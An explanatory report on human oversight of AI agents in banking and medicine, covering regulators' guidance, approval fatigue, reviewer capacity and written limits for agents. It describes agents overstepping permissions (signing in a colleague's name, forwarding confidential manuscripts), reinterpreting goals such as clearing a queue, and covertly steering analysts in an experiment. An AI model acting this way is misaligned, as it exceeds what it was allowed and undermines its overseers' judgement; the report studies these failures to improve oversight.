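The Board's June draft recommends that firms reward the quality of oversight decisions, study when people override the AI, and check whether the overseers are effective. Two warning signs are a reviewer who always agrees with the agent and one who overrides it so often that the agent must be badly misaligned. It also recommends that staff who did not design or develop the system monitor it after deployment. A firm that buys its AI should ask how far the supplier designed it for human oversight, and who oversees the supplier's updates.

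The draft adds limits on what agents may do. Some actions should need a person's approval, such as those that are high-risk or outside the scope people first set. Payments above a certain value might need approval from one or two people, and a firm could keep agents out of payment systems altogether, so that a person has to carry out the transaction. The draft also suggests recording an agent's intermediate steps, its reasoning at each decision point and its "interpretation of success". For the alert-closing agent, that last entry could show whether it treated clearing the queue as success.

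### What changed in the final text

The Board strengthened its advice on agents in the final text of 15 October 2026. CNA reports that the Board cited comments on the draft, firms' growing interest in agents, and agents' distinct risks and controls. The Board now calls more intensive human oversight "critical" in higher-risk uses and says firms should set clear, risk-based triggers for when an agent must ask for approval. InfoCom's *Ανθρώπινη έγκριση βάσει κινδύνου προτείνει το FSB για τους AI agents* (2026), a Greek account of the same text, describes these triggers as specific conditions that each firm defines for each use. The June draft already included approvals at "appropriate checkpoints", so the main change is that firms should decide in advance what those checkpoints are.

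In the passage that replaced the advice about "synthetic employees", the Board also warns that agents "may interpret pre-defined goals in unexpected ways". This warning deserves more attention than it got, because most rules on oversight assume that a system will serve the purpose people write down for it. The Board accepts that an agent can pursue something else even when people have defined its goal clearly. PYMNTS quotes a related passage in which the Board says highly autonomous agents may act "unpredictably or outside intended boundaries".

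The warning makes the triggers harder to write. Ordinary software can apply a rule to refer any alert that involves more than €50,000, but a rule to refer any alert that looks unusual leaves the agent to decide what is unusual, and an agent that has reinterpreted its goal may well reinterpret this too. A firm that takes the warning seriously should prefer triggers that do not depend on the agent's judgement, even though these will miss some of the cases that matter.

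### How the industry responded

The trade body techUK, in its *Response to Consultation*, called the draft's coverage of oversight and agents thorough and consistent with its members' experience of live systems, though it wanted more about the role of insurance. The consultancy RGP, in its own *Response to Consultation*, found the discussion of risks far thinner than that of benefits. It said the draft supported the benefits with case studies but covered the risks in general bullet points, which left readers to do much of the interpretation.

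RGP's point is valid on oversight. The draft tells firms to define "an appropriate frequency" for it but doesn't specify whether a bank's manager should sample ten closed alerts a day or two hundred. The Board could reply that the right number depends on the bank.

Other responses bear on whether firms can find good enough overseers. ICMA (2026), which represents the international bond market, proposed workforce planning as a possible separate sound practice, with continuous training for employees and some familiarity with AI for everyone. EthicAI, a company that sells independent assessments of AI governance, wrote in its *Response to Consultation* that an outside assessor can see the gap between what organisations attest to and what they do. EthicAI has an interest in that argument, but the weakness it describes is real, because under Sound Practice 10 a firm largely judges its own overseers.

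### The Financial Conduct Authority's examples

In the UK, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how financial firms treat their customers, published examples of good and poor practice on 19 October 2026. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *FCA Publishes Good And Poor Practice And Sets Out Its Latest Thinking* (2026) describes 20 short case studies, which the FCA calls illustrative and expects to change as practice develops. They are relevant to AI that a firm builds, buys, receives inside another product or gives to staff as a decision aid, and also to agents.

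The examples create no new duties, and firms remain bound by the FCA's existing rulebook. Lewis Silkin's *Building AI The Right Way* (2026) emphasises that firms cannot pass their responsibility to an algorithm or a supplier. The central rule is the Consumer Duty, which requires firms to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Good practice includes testing outcomes for different groups of customers and monitoring those outcomes once the system is live. The FCA criticises firms that trap vulnerable customers in rigid automated processes, or that rely on language models to recognise vulnerability without testing whether the models can do so.

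A duty about outcomes has an advantage with agents because it applies regardless of which steps the agent chose. If applicants with irregular incomes keep abandoning the lending agent's form, the bank must explain that bad outcome even if no one can identify a decision. The duty could therefore cover the case that Article 22 might miss.

The disadvantage is that the firm must be able to observe the outcome. A bank can count abandoned applications, but it cannot count the money launderers it missed when it closed alerts, because it would need to know who they were.

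In a speech on the same day, Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, confirmed that its rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses. The Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026) reports that she called near-miss reporting for agents a regulatory priority. The university agent's attempt to sign in a colleague's name, which the system refused, might be an example of a near miss. A firm can report such an attempt only if it notices it, and a blocked action causes no loss that would draw the firm's attention.

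Although the FCA is the regulator most confident in its existing rules, Rusu said that it would work with industry, other regulators and AI developers on a framework for agents that act for customers. The framework would cover the agents' identity, the authority that people delegate to them, who is accountable and how the agents carry out transactions.

### A prescription pilot in Utah

In medicine, one regulator started with close human review and planned to relax it. In January 2026 Utah announced a pilot with a company called Doctronic, whose AI system renews prescriptions for people with long-term conditions. Normally a licensed professional must do this. Utah can grant a company temporary relief from such rules in return for agreed safeguards, so the safeguards in this pilot bind only Doctronic.

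The pilot covered about 190 common medicines and left out painkillers with a risk of abuse, drugs for attention deficit disorder and injections. A patient answers questions from the system, and the system either renews the prescription or passes the case to a doctor. Under the plan, doctors would review the first 250 renewals in each class of medicine before they took effect. After that, the system could renew medicines in that class without prior approval.

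As with the bank's test alerts, a clean result from only 250 renewals would still be consistent with a true rate of harm of up to about 1.2%. A rate just under that limit would mean nearly 120 harmful renewals in the next 10,000. The real rate may be far lower, and human doctors also renew prescriptions that they should not. Even so, the checks that continue afterwards matter more than the opening review. A doctor who approves a renewal also sees only the file. If the patient falls ill two months later, that result has to reach whoever decides how much autonomy to allow.

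Utah's design creates nearly ideal conditions for human oversight. The system has one job, each renewal is a separate decision, and a doctor can review it before it reaches the pharmacy. Most reviews concern a question the doctors answer every week in their own practice. Utah obtained these conditions by keeping the system so narrow that it chooses very few of its own steps and is barely an agent.

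### What the rules assume

These requirements come from different bodies and cover different work, but they mostly assume a system like Utah's, which has a fixed purpose, recognisable decision points, time for people to step in, and a competent person available to do so.

The AI Act ties oversight to a system's "intended purpose", meaning the use that the developer specifies. If the alert-closing agent's real aim changed from finding launderers to clearing the queue, its specified purpose would stay the same. The Act also requires developers to manage risks throughout a system's life and to monitor it after sale. These checks work if the developer compares the system's behavior with its intended purpose. A developer will find nothing wrong if it only confirms that the agent still closes alerts at the expected rate and with well-written reasons.

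Decision points are easy to find when a model produces one output per case. If the lending agent takes 30 steps on each of 200 applications a day, a reviewer who spent 30 seconds on each of the 6,000 steps would need 50 hours. Reviewing only the 200 final decisions, at five minutes each, would take under 17 hours. Three people could manage that, but they would be relying on the other 5,800 steps to have produced a fair picture of each applicant. The Board's draft improves on Article 14 here because the Board asks firms to document the intermediate steps, though a person or another system still has to read that documentation.

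The assumption regulators have questioned most is that people will have time to intervene. According to TechCentral, the Board warned in the June draft that the risks of autonomous AI can "materialise at great speed" and that agents might stray from a firm's intentions before staff know or can react. Unlike a stop button, the Board's payment controls give people more time, because when a person has to carry out the transaction, the agent's speed no longer determines how long they have to think.

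The requirement for a competent reviewer is the hardest to meet as agents improve. A bank can train its staff, as ICMA suggests, and give them authority. But Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of experiments and found that people tended to make a system worse when it was already better at the task than they were. A person may meet every requirement of Article 26 and still lower the quality of the decisions. Regulators seldom acknowledge this possibility. A bank that assesses its overseers, as the Board asks, can at least find out whether this is happening.

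For the moment, many firms avoid these difficulties. The Bank of England and the FCA surveyed UK financial firms and published the results on 26 October 2026. According to The Legal 500, 80% of the 105 firms that answered the full survey had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out. The figures cover only the firms that took part, but they suggest that the typical agent in British finance still fits the rules reasonably well, and that the agents firms may want next are the ones that don't.

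### Whether principles can stretch

Many regulators and lawyers think broad principles can cover agents without much rewriting. Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, told a parliamentary committee on 13 October that his priority was to use the regulator's existing powers to the full, and the FCA is not yet asking for new ones. Similarly, according to the law-firm analysis that Mondaq published, firms with mature risk programmes can often meet the Board's practices by extending what they already have.

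Good evidence supports this position. The SCHUFA judgment applied a general rule about automated decisions to an agency that claimed not to make any. The Consumer Duty works without a list of the steps an agent may take. But detailed rules go out of date quickly in this field, and the Board's advice about synthetic employees lasted four months.

Critics can answer that a principle may become too broad for anyone to carry out. Under the law, the person whom the bank names as overseer of the lending agent should understand the agent's limits and interpret its output correctly, but the agent takes 6,000 steps a day. The Board itself regards real-time human monitoring of agents as impractical at scale, yet leaves people and institutions ultimately accountable. The overseer is likely to end up with a dashboard of daily totals and a written procedure that describes the dashboard as oversight. If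 the agent then treats some applicants unfairly for a year, she is the person named in that procedure as the overseer.

The critics are right about the danger, but the duties are seldom strictly impossible to meet, because they are qualified. Article 14 requires that overseers be enabled to do their work "as appropriate and proportionate". Under the Board's draft, firms should design AI for meaningful oversight "as far as technically possible". These qualifiers keep the duties realistic, but they also allow the duties to shrink as an agent becomes harder to oversee, so the agents that are hardest to manage could end up being supervised the least.

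Article 14 can also be read more strictly. It begins by requiring that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system, and the qualification about proportion comes later, in the list of what overseers must be able to do. If nobody can effectively oversee the lending agent in its present role, the natural conclusion is that the developer may not sell it for that role. The bank could still use an agent with less freedom, such as one that gathers documents and leaves refusals to people. The Board's draft includes a milder version of this idea, a compensating control that confines an AI system to lower-risk areas until concerns abate.

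This reading would extend the principles to the agent by limiting what it may do, not by weakening the oversight duty. Firms would lose some of the savings they bought the agent for, so they will probably resist it. Courts will not enforce this reading under Article 14 before December 2027.

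## Approving an agent's actions one by one

The most direct way to control an agent is to make it wait for a person's approval before each action. This protects customers only if the reviewer understands each action, has time to check it, and keeps paying attention after the first few hundred requests.

### What a reviewer needs to know

At an approval step, the harness holds the model's chosen action and shows it to a person, who allows it, refuses it or tells the agent to do something else. After a refusal, the model usually looks for another way to proceed. In manual mode, Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, asks for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

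For the alert-closing agent, a request might read "Close alert: seasonal rise in cash, street festival" and offer only "approve" or "refuse". This leaves out information an investigator would need to decide well. She would need to know the agent's plan, since this may be the fifth alert it is closing for the same owner, and its current state, including which records it has read and which searches failed. She would also need to know the action's full effect, because closing an alert might also lower the customer's risk rating, and the alternatives, such as asking the branch for till receipts.

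*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) finds that most approval requests in commercial products consist of a raw command on a single line. Previews of changes and outlines of plans give the user far more information, but products tend to use them only for file edits and whole plans.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 incident reports about agents and finds that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request was uninformative; some incidents involved both. In one case, the agent asked permission to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine, but approving it allows everything the file contains. A bank investigator who approves "update customer record" without seeing which fields will change is in a similar position.

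Checking the finished work does not make up for what these approvals miss. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) points out that an agent's actions can have effects that never appear in the code it delivers. Similarly, the bank's agent could send a customer's details to an outside search service and still write a sound closing note.

According to Mitchell and colleagues in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, an approver must judge each step as an expert in the task, follow the plan, remember earlier actions and anticipate side effects, often while trying to do her own work. The agent's explanation may not help, because the reasoning it displays does not always reflect what drove the action. Drawing on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, Passi and Singh (2026) add in *The Oversight Fallacy* that overseers need to know enough about a system's capabilities and limitations.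 An investigator can learn where the agent tends to fail only from experience or training, not from a single request.

### How many actions people can check

Even a well-informed reviewer has limited time. In an invented example, a large bank's agent closes 20,000 alerts a day, 20 of them wrongly, and an investigator needs three minutes to check each closure. Checking every closure to look for the 20 errors would take 1,000 hours a day, or about 167 people each doing six hours of careful review.

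Suppose it has ten. They can check 1,200 closures a day, or 6%. The number of wrong closures they catch is

20 × s × d,

where s is the share of wrong closures that reach a reviewer and d is the share of those that she recognises. If the reviewers take a random sample and recognise 70% of the errors in it, they catch 20 × 0.06 × 0.7 = 0.84 a day. More than 19 of the 20 get through.

Now suppose that software picks the 1,200 closures for review and that its selection includes 80% of the 20 wrong ones. If the same ten people catch 70% of the wrong closures they review, they will catch an average of 20 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 11.2.

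| Reviewers | What they check | Wrong closures caught per day |
|---|---|---|
| 167 | Every closure | 14 |
| 10 | A random 6% | 0.84 |
| 20 | A random 12% | 1.68 |
| 10 | 6%, chosen by a filter that finds 80% of errors | 11.2 |
| 10 | 6%, chosen by a filter that finds 30% of errors | 4.2 |

With the better filter, ten people catch 80% as many errors as 167 people who check everything. The protection then depends mostly on the filter. If launderers discover a pattern that the filter ranks as safe, no reviewer will see the closures that fit it.

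Errors are also rare among the files that reviewers see. In the random sample, one closure in 1,000 is wrong, so a reviewer who checks 120 a day sees a wrong one about every eight working days. With the filter, she sees one or two a day. If reviewers also reopen 5% of the good closures by mistake, the team reopens about 59 good closures a day to catch 11 bad ones. Those false alarms may well be worth it when the harm is serious, but a manager who looks only at the reopened files will see mostly good closures.

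Review is expensive, so there will be pressure to speed it up. Human oversight accounted for 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of one bank's customer-service agent, according to a McKinsey finding cited in *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion article by an executive at the database company MongoDB. If the alert reviewers halved their time per file, they could check twice as many closures. But if they then recognised only 35% of the errors, checking a random sample would still catch 0.84 errors a day, while the bank's records would show twice as much human review.

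### What happens to reviewers over time

The calculation assumes that d stays at 70% all day and from year to year. Research on automation gives several reasons to doubt this.

In 1983, Lisanne Bainbridge called it an irony of automation that operators lose skill and awareness of the situation as a system takes over more of their work, which leaves them least prepared to step in when it matters most. An investigator who used to work through alerts herself knew what a restaurant's takings look like in a normal week. After two years of approving an agent's decisions to close alerts, she may no longer be sure, yet the bank relies on her to notice abnormal takings.

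Automation bias can affect reviewers even before they tire. In an Anthropic experiment reported in October 2026, 50 experienced analysts used Claude Code to assess a fictional advice programme for farms. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers secretly told each agent to favour one option, picked at random, and to argue for it without misrepresenting the data. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* reports that the analysts followed the agent in 86% of choices, compared with about 50% expected if it had no influence. In a later survey, 52% of respondents still felt that the final recommendation reflected their own judgement more than the agent's.

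Neither option was wrong, so this was not automation bias in the strict sense. The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favoured extending the programme to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended this, compared with 36% when it favoured the alternative. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI's position in 86% of cases* reports Anthropic's caveats that there was only one task and that the agents were deliberately set up to take sides. Still, reviewers who follow an agent this readily without noticing will probably struggle to catch its mistakes.

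Approval fatigue is the loss of attention that comes with repeated approval requests. Anthropic tested it by hiring 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study and replacing one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not for what. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that they refused the dangerous command 13.6% of the time. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

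These rates are very low, but they don't reliably predict how a bank's reviewers would perform. The testers had none of their own work at stake, and Anthropic published the result to explain why it was replacing manual approval with an automated check. People who got through 50 requests may also have been quicker to click from the start, so fatigue may explain only part of the fall. Nor does tiredness explain why the early rate was only 17%. If the bank's ten reviewers did no better than 13.6%, they would catch about two wrong closures a day with the good filter instead of 11.

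Loss of skill takes longer to appear. The best-known medical evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel for growths that could become cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at centres in Poland that had introduced an AI system to point out such growths. In colonoscopies performed without AI, the doctors detected growths in a smaller share of patients after the system was introduced than before. The study was observational, so changes in workload or in the mix of patients might explain some of the difference. The doctors were also using AI to aid their own examinations, which differs from supervising an agent.

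Losing skills would be a serious problem for approval because a reviewer is useful only if she can judge a case independently. Mitchell and colleagues are especially worried about beginners. Unlike a doctor who loses a skill she once had, a trainee investigator who starts out by approving an agent's decisions to close cases may never learn to investigate.

### How programmers approve agents' work

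Most field data on approvals come from software development. In February 2026, Anthropic published a study of how people use Claude Code. The Decoder reports that new users let the agent act without approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises with experience. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* puts interruptions at roughly 5% of turns for new users and 9% for experienced ones, and interprets the change as a deliberate switch from approving each action to watching and stepping in.

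That reading is plausible, but the figures don't show whether experienced users catch more mistakes. Users who no longer approve actions in advance can object only by interrupting. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces text from the study, adds that manual approval is the default setting, so part of the trend may be users adjusting the product to suit their preferences.

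Anthropic's later figures suggest that many users find approval requests a nuisance. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approved some commands automatically, and nearly all of these rules were broad enough to permit almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. Users approved 97% of the requests they did receive.

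Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate does not prove that people have stopped reading them. In the bank's random sample, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of closures. The planted command is more informative than the 97% because Anthropic knew that reviewers should refuse it.

The best evidence on reviewers' workload comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief told its engineers to double their output with AI. The study counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that another developer normally reviews before they are accepted. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, so the load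 per reviewer had doubled.

The share of changes that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%. Substantive reviews, those with at least one comment from a person, fell from about 39% of changes to 21%, while approvals without comment stayed at about half. The total number of changes had tripled, so reviewers as a group were still commenting on more changes than before, but they could not keep up. Automated review spread from about 19% of changes to 84%.

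Developers later reversed about the same share of changes as before, which He and colleagues treat as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They warn that many defects and maintenance problems never lead to a reversal, so slower damage is still possible. Alternatively, much of the earlier review may have been unnecessary, and the company may have lost little by dropping it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) looked at public AI projects from 224 organisations and found that people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappears when each contributor counts equally, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for much of it.

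AI review does not clearly make it easier for human reviewers to keep up either. In interviews and a survey for *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), developers said that AI review helped with speed and quality, but those who used it did not report less difficulty keeping up. One company, StrongDM, has given up on human review and instructs its agents that humans must not review the code.

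### From software to banking and medicine

Regulated institutions face the same limit on review capacity. Whenever an agent produces decisions faster than an institution can add reviewers, each decision gets less attention or fewer decisions get reviewed. Reviewers in these settings probably also tend to stop reading repeated requests, because that tendency depends on people's attention and very little on the subject. Doctors, for example, were already tiring of repeated software alerts before agents arrived.

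The reassuring result about quality is much less likely to hold outside software. Programmers can run automated tests on a change before they accept it, often reverse it within minutes, and see quickly if the product breaks. Zhu and Cai observe that a narrow coding agent with tests and a record of every change may be easier to verify than a stronger general agent that operates an account through its screen. Wrongly closing an alert at a bank causes no visible fault, and although a wrong prescription may cause visible harm, a doctor cannot reverse it as she would a line of code. A bank could therefore cut review as the software company did and see no rise in complaints, even while letting through much more illicit money.

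Some differences favour the regulated professions. A programmer who approves her own agent's commands has a reason to say yes, because she wants the task finished. A bank can appoint reviewers who gain nothing from a closure, train them, and hold them to professional duties. They will probably do better than Anthropic's testers, but the bank should measure this before relying on it.

### Remedies for the reviewer

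Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". As an agent needs less correction, its overseer has fewer occasions to look for evidence or form her own view, so her judgement and knowledge of the task decline. They add that developers often use people's approvals to train and evaluate agents. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward agents for confident summaries that are easy to approve, which would make the next reviewer's job harder.

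Evidence supports the separate steps, but much of it concerns people who use AI for their own work, not people who supervise it. The loop as a whole remains a hypothesis, and Mitchell and colleagues call it a potential loop. If skill erodes from using AI to do the work rather than from supervising it, a bank could keep some investigators working cases without AI and choose its reviewers from that group.

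Some people expect users to learn how far to trust agents, as they did with search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions partway through a plan. They also doubt that reviewers will have time to adapt, because agents are changing so quickly.

They propose several remedies:

- **Deliberate friction.** The reviewer records her own decision before she sees the agent's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change her mind.
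- **Rotation and breaks.** Reviewers move between tasks, and between working with AI and without it, before their attention fades.
- **Practice without the system.** Reviewers regularly do the underlying work themselves.
- **Planted errors.** A reviewer who misses them gets a break, a different task or more training.
- **Separate roles.** Nobody who benefits from an approval is responsible for giving it.

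The case for these remedies rests mostly on earlier research into automation and human attention. Mitchell and colleagues do not test them on people who supervise agents. Friction has the most direct support, from experiments by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) that made people think before accepting an AI's recommendation. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) interpret that research as showing that an interruption helps only if it makes people engage, and a second confirmation box may just add another click. Users may also dislike designs that make them rely less on the AI, so suppliers have little commercial reason to offer such designs.

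The experiment with the analysts casts some doubt on asking reviewers to commit to an answer first. Analysts who had already stated a preference switched in 60% of cases when the agent argued for the other option, compared with 6% when it agreed. Both options were reasonable, so switching was not a mistake, and people may defend a judgement more firmly when it is correct. A record of the first answer is still useful because it lets the bank see how often the agent changes reviewers' minds and whether the outcomes improve.

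The bank can estimate how many more errors the team would miss if reviewers spent time practicing without the system. Suppose each reviewer spends one day a week investigating alerts unaided, and the team catches a fifth fewer errors as a result. With a detection rate of 70%, the team would then catch 56% of errors overall. The practice is worthwhile if it maintains that 70% rate when the rate would otherwise have fallen below 56%. Nobody seems to know how fast investigators lose their skill, so the bank would have to measure this by planting errors. That is a form of workplace surveillance, and reviewers may learn to recognize the planted files without getting better at finding real errors.

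### Fewer, better-chosen approvals

A common reply is that institutions ask for too many approvals, and that people would do well with a few important ones. Anthropic's usage data give this some support. Users reject only 3% of requests to run individual commands but 39% of the plans Claude Code proposes. A plan gives people more to think about and arrives before the work starts. However, a user may reject a plan because she would prefer a different approach, and recognizing that preference is easier than spotting a dangerous step. An agent may also depart from a plan after she has approved it.

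*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) simulates approval fatigue by making each request increase the chance that the reviewer approves the next one. In the simulation, reducing the number of requests helps only if the important ones remain. The paper assumes how strong the fatigue is, and the ranking of the policies changes with that assumption, so a bank cannot use the simulation to decide how many requests to allow.

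Shi and DiFranzo would require human approval before an agent acts when the action is consequential and hard to reverse, when uncertainty is high, or when other people will be affected. Of the 63 public papers and documents about agents they examined, 40 clearly described how the agents use their tools, but only six clearly described where such checkpoints go. The Business Times article similarly suggests requiring human judgement for a large transfer to a new recipient, but not for an agent gathering documents within tight permissions.

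Approving actions one by one works well for payments, since the amount and the recipient are known in advance. It works less well for the alert-closing agent, because a wrong closure looks like thousands of routine ones. For this agent, the bank depends on a filter to select the closures that deserve attention.

Human reviewers may also catch few of the dangerous actions that an automated filter misses. In Anthropic's test, the automated check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the human testers refused only six of those, or about 5%. They caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands overall, so the two rates presumably differ because some commands were harder for both people and software to recognise. A bank that adds human reviewers behind its filter should therefore not assume that they will catch the errors it misses as often as they catch errors in general.

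### Whether approval rules make matters worse

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, made a more fundamental objection in 2022. He argued that people often cannot do what oversight rules require of them, and that the rules then legitimise flawed systems. An agency can adopt a doubtful system because a person will check its output, and when something goes wrong, attention falls on that person instead of on whoever chose the system.

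The objection applies to the bank with ten reviewers and a random sample. If its directors approved the agent because "humans review its decisions", the review did harm. Without it, somebody would have had to argue that the agent was safe enough to close 20,000 alerts a day on its own, and the directors might have rejected the agent.

Green's argument is weaker where a firm would deploy the system anyway, because abolishing the approval step would then remove a small protection without replacing it. Some approvals also serve a purpose besides catching errors. The Business Times article accepts that a checkpoint may be necessary for audit or accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene, as long as the bank can explain what risk the checkpoint controls.

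A regulator could answer much of the objection by refusing to count an approval step as a safeguard until the firm has measured how many wrongful actions it catches. The bank would then have to tell its directors that ten people reviewing a random sample stop about 4% of the agent's wrongful closures, and the directors could decide whether to deploy the agent anyway.

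## Setting an agent's limits before it acts

Ten people who review a random sample of an agent's decisions stop about 4% of its mistakes. A bank might get more from those ten people by having them set the agent's terms before it starts, when they have no queue of requests to handle. Baum and colleagues call this anticipatory oversight. People decide what the agent is for, what it may do and when it must ask a person. Afterwards they study what it did and revise those terms. They can still intervene while the agent runs, but mostly at points they chose beforehand.

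The secretary agent that turned away a professor's students shows why limits need to be set before an agent acts. It handles dozens of messages an hour, so if the professor approved each one, she would be doing the secretary's job herself. If she looked only at weekly totals, the number of declined meetings would seem normal for a busy person. No one would think to count students separately unless someone had already written down that they matter.

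The same agent also forwards unpublished manuscripts. Each time it has a decent reason, because a fellow researcher has asked for a relevant paper. After half a dozen such messages, confidential work has spread far more widely than the professor would have allowed.

### Where the idea comes from

The engineer Thomas Sheridan studied people who supervise automated machinery instead of operating it. As Baum and colleagues summarise his work, the supervisor plans the task, teaches the computer, monitors it, intervenes when necessary and learns from the result. Monitoring is the hardest of these to keep doing well, and as automation increases, there is less that a person can usefully watch. Most of the supervisor's valuable work therefore shifts to planning and teaching beforehand, and to learning afterwards.

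Peter Drucker described a similar idea in management theory in 1954. A manager who delegates a complex task sets the goals and constraints, does not interfere, and judges the performance at the end. Principal-agent theory, a branch of economics, examines the same relationship when the agent doing the work knows more than the principal who assigned it. The principal relies on lists of permitted actions, reports, and constraints that make departures detectable.

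Some of this does not apply to machines. The economic theory assumes that agents have their own interests, which the principal can align through incentives such as a bonus. Baum and colleagues keep the theory's tools but replace the conflict of interests with misalignment and drift.

Drucker's manager also relies on the standards a subordinate has learned from the profession. A new investigator at a bank has usually worked among colleagues who would be ashamed to close a suspicious file. Her manager can ask her why a case matters and correct her if she is wrong. An AI agent may answer that question very well and still behave no differently afterwards. Baum and colleagues conclude that people must write down the reasons a human colleague would have absorbed.

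This contrast is easy to exaggerate, because language models are trained on a great deal of text about banking and professional ethics, and some of it affects what they do. Their training includes much less about any particular workplace. In Chen's experiment on summarised records, violations of an organisation's own rules rose far more than violations of general safety norms. Written terms are probably most useful for these local rules.

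*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) makes a similar proposal for weapons, based on the advance care directive, in which patients record the treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander would prepare an "advance control directive" for a system that acts too fast, or too slowly, for a person to follow. Before that, people would rehearse with the system in simulations that run at a human pace. A bank could rehearse in the same way by replaying a day of old alerts slowly enough for its investigators to debate each closure. The medical comparison is limited because patients' directives concern their own bodies, whereas commanders and banks make decisions about other people.

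### What an agenda contains

Baum and colleagues call the written terms a normative agenda. It is an explicit record of the conditions under which someone delegates work to an agent, in a form that the agent can follow and the person can inspect, justify and revise. It has four kinds of content:

- **Purposes.** What the agent should pursue, and which purpose takes priority when two conflict.
- **Authorisation boundaries.** Which actions, tools, data and counterparties it may use.
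- **Considerations.** The duties, values and institutional norms that should guide it when the rules do not settle a case.
- **Escalation triggers.** The conditions under which it must hand control to a person, such as high stakes, an unfamiliar situation or signs of drift. The Financial Stability Board's approval triggers belong here.

Much of this comes with the professor's roles. She supervises students, works with collaborators, belongs to a university with a confidentiality policy and receives money from a funder. These roles can conflict, for instance when a student needs urgent help on the day the funder expects a report. She may also privately want stricter confidentiality than the university requires. The agenda then has to set one standard or the other, and she may not realize she had a choice until the agent has already forwarded manuscripts.

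Considerations are hard to reduce to a list of rules, because a new fact can cancel an old reason. For example, the agent may decline unsolicited press requests, but it should not decline one from a long-standing collaborator who is writing as a journalist. Baum and colleagues treat this as a normal feature of practical reasoning. They want the agenda to preserve the reasons behind each constraint, which helps the agent and a reviewer recognise when a constraint no longer makes sense.

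The professor improves the agenda by using it. In the specification phase, she writes it, perhaps after trying a draft on a simulated agent. In the inspection phase, after the agent has run, she compares what it did with what she wrote. She realizes from the declined meetings that she held a commitment to students she had never written down, so she adds it. She also finds cases where the agent had to choose between two considerations because she had not ranked them, and a neglected student gets the chance to object. Baum and colleagues call the repeated cycle a spiral because each round should improve the agenda. Some rounds take place within a single session, while others follow a review of many months' work.

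### An agenda for the alert-closing agent

A short agenda for the bank's agent might look like this:

| Part | What the bank writes |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Find possible money laundering and send it to an investigator. Clearing the queue comes second, and alerts may wait overnight. |
| Boundaries | Read account histories, customer files, company registers and the news. Close or refer alerts. Do not contact customers, change risk ratings, or close an alert on anyone already under investigation. |
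| Considerations | An innocent explanation should account for the size of a rise in cash as well as its timing. An explanation is weaker when several connected customers share it. |
| Triggers | Refer any alert above €50,000, and any that would be the fourth closure in 30 days for businesses with the same owner. Stop and call the manager after 930 closures in a day. |

The last trigger is a crude test of whether clearing the queue has become the agent's goal, since the agent normally closes about 900 of the 1,000 daily alerts.

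This agenda handles the twelve restaurants with one owner that all attribute their extra cash to the same festival. The agent may find every explanation convincing and close the first three alerts, but the fourth goes to an investigator, who can reopen the others. Ordinary software can use the company register to count closures per owner, so this protection does not depend on the agent's judgement.

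Now suppose the owner registers each restaurant in the name of a different relative and keeps every rise below €50,000, so that no trigger applies. The agent should give less weight to an explanation that connected customers share. The cashiers know that the same man brings the cash to the same branch every Monday, but nothing in the files the agent can read connects these customers, so it closes all twelve alerts while following the agenda perfectly.

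Inspection might still catch the scheme. Each file will look sound when read alone, but a reviewer who groups the month's closures by explanation may notice that twelve closures from a street with five restaurants cite its festival. The bank could then add a trigger for repeated use of one event.

The bank also has to settle who writes the agenda. The head of compliance may want more referrals and the operations manager a shorter queue; under the first row of the table, compliance prevails. Baum and colleagues limit their account to a single person who supervises one or more agents. They acknowledge that it would need further work to cover an institution or several people who share oversight. This is a serious gap for regulated firms, although writing the agenda at least reveals managers' disagreements before the agent resolves them in its own way.

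### What makes an agenda bind

An agenda has no effect on an agent unless something makes the agent's behaviour follow it. Baum and colleagues distinguish three kinds of mechanism.

They call the first mechanism alignment, meaning that the agent is disposed to respond to the agenda's reasons. Only an agent with this disposition can apply a consideration that nobody has turned into a rule, but alignment is also the least certain mechanism. In tests by Lee and colleagues, agents broke a rule far more often when it appeared in an internal document than when the user stated it in the instruction. A bank that files its agenda with its other policies is therefore taking a considerable risk.

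Internal containment builds constraints into the agent's own decision process. For example, the software may block calls to certain tools regardless of the model's output. Baum and colleagues describe a more ambitious design in which one module determines which types of action are permissible, another selects the most useful action of those types, and a guard enforces the result.

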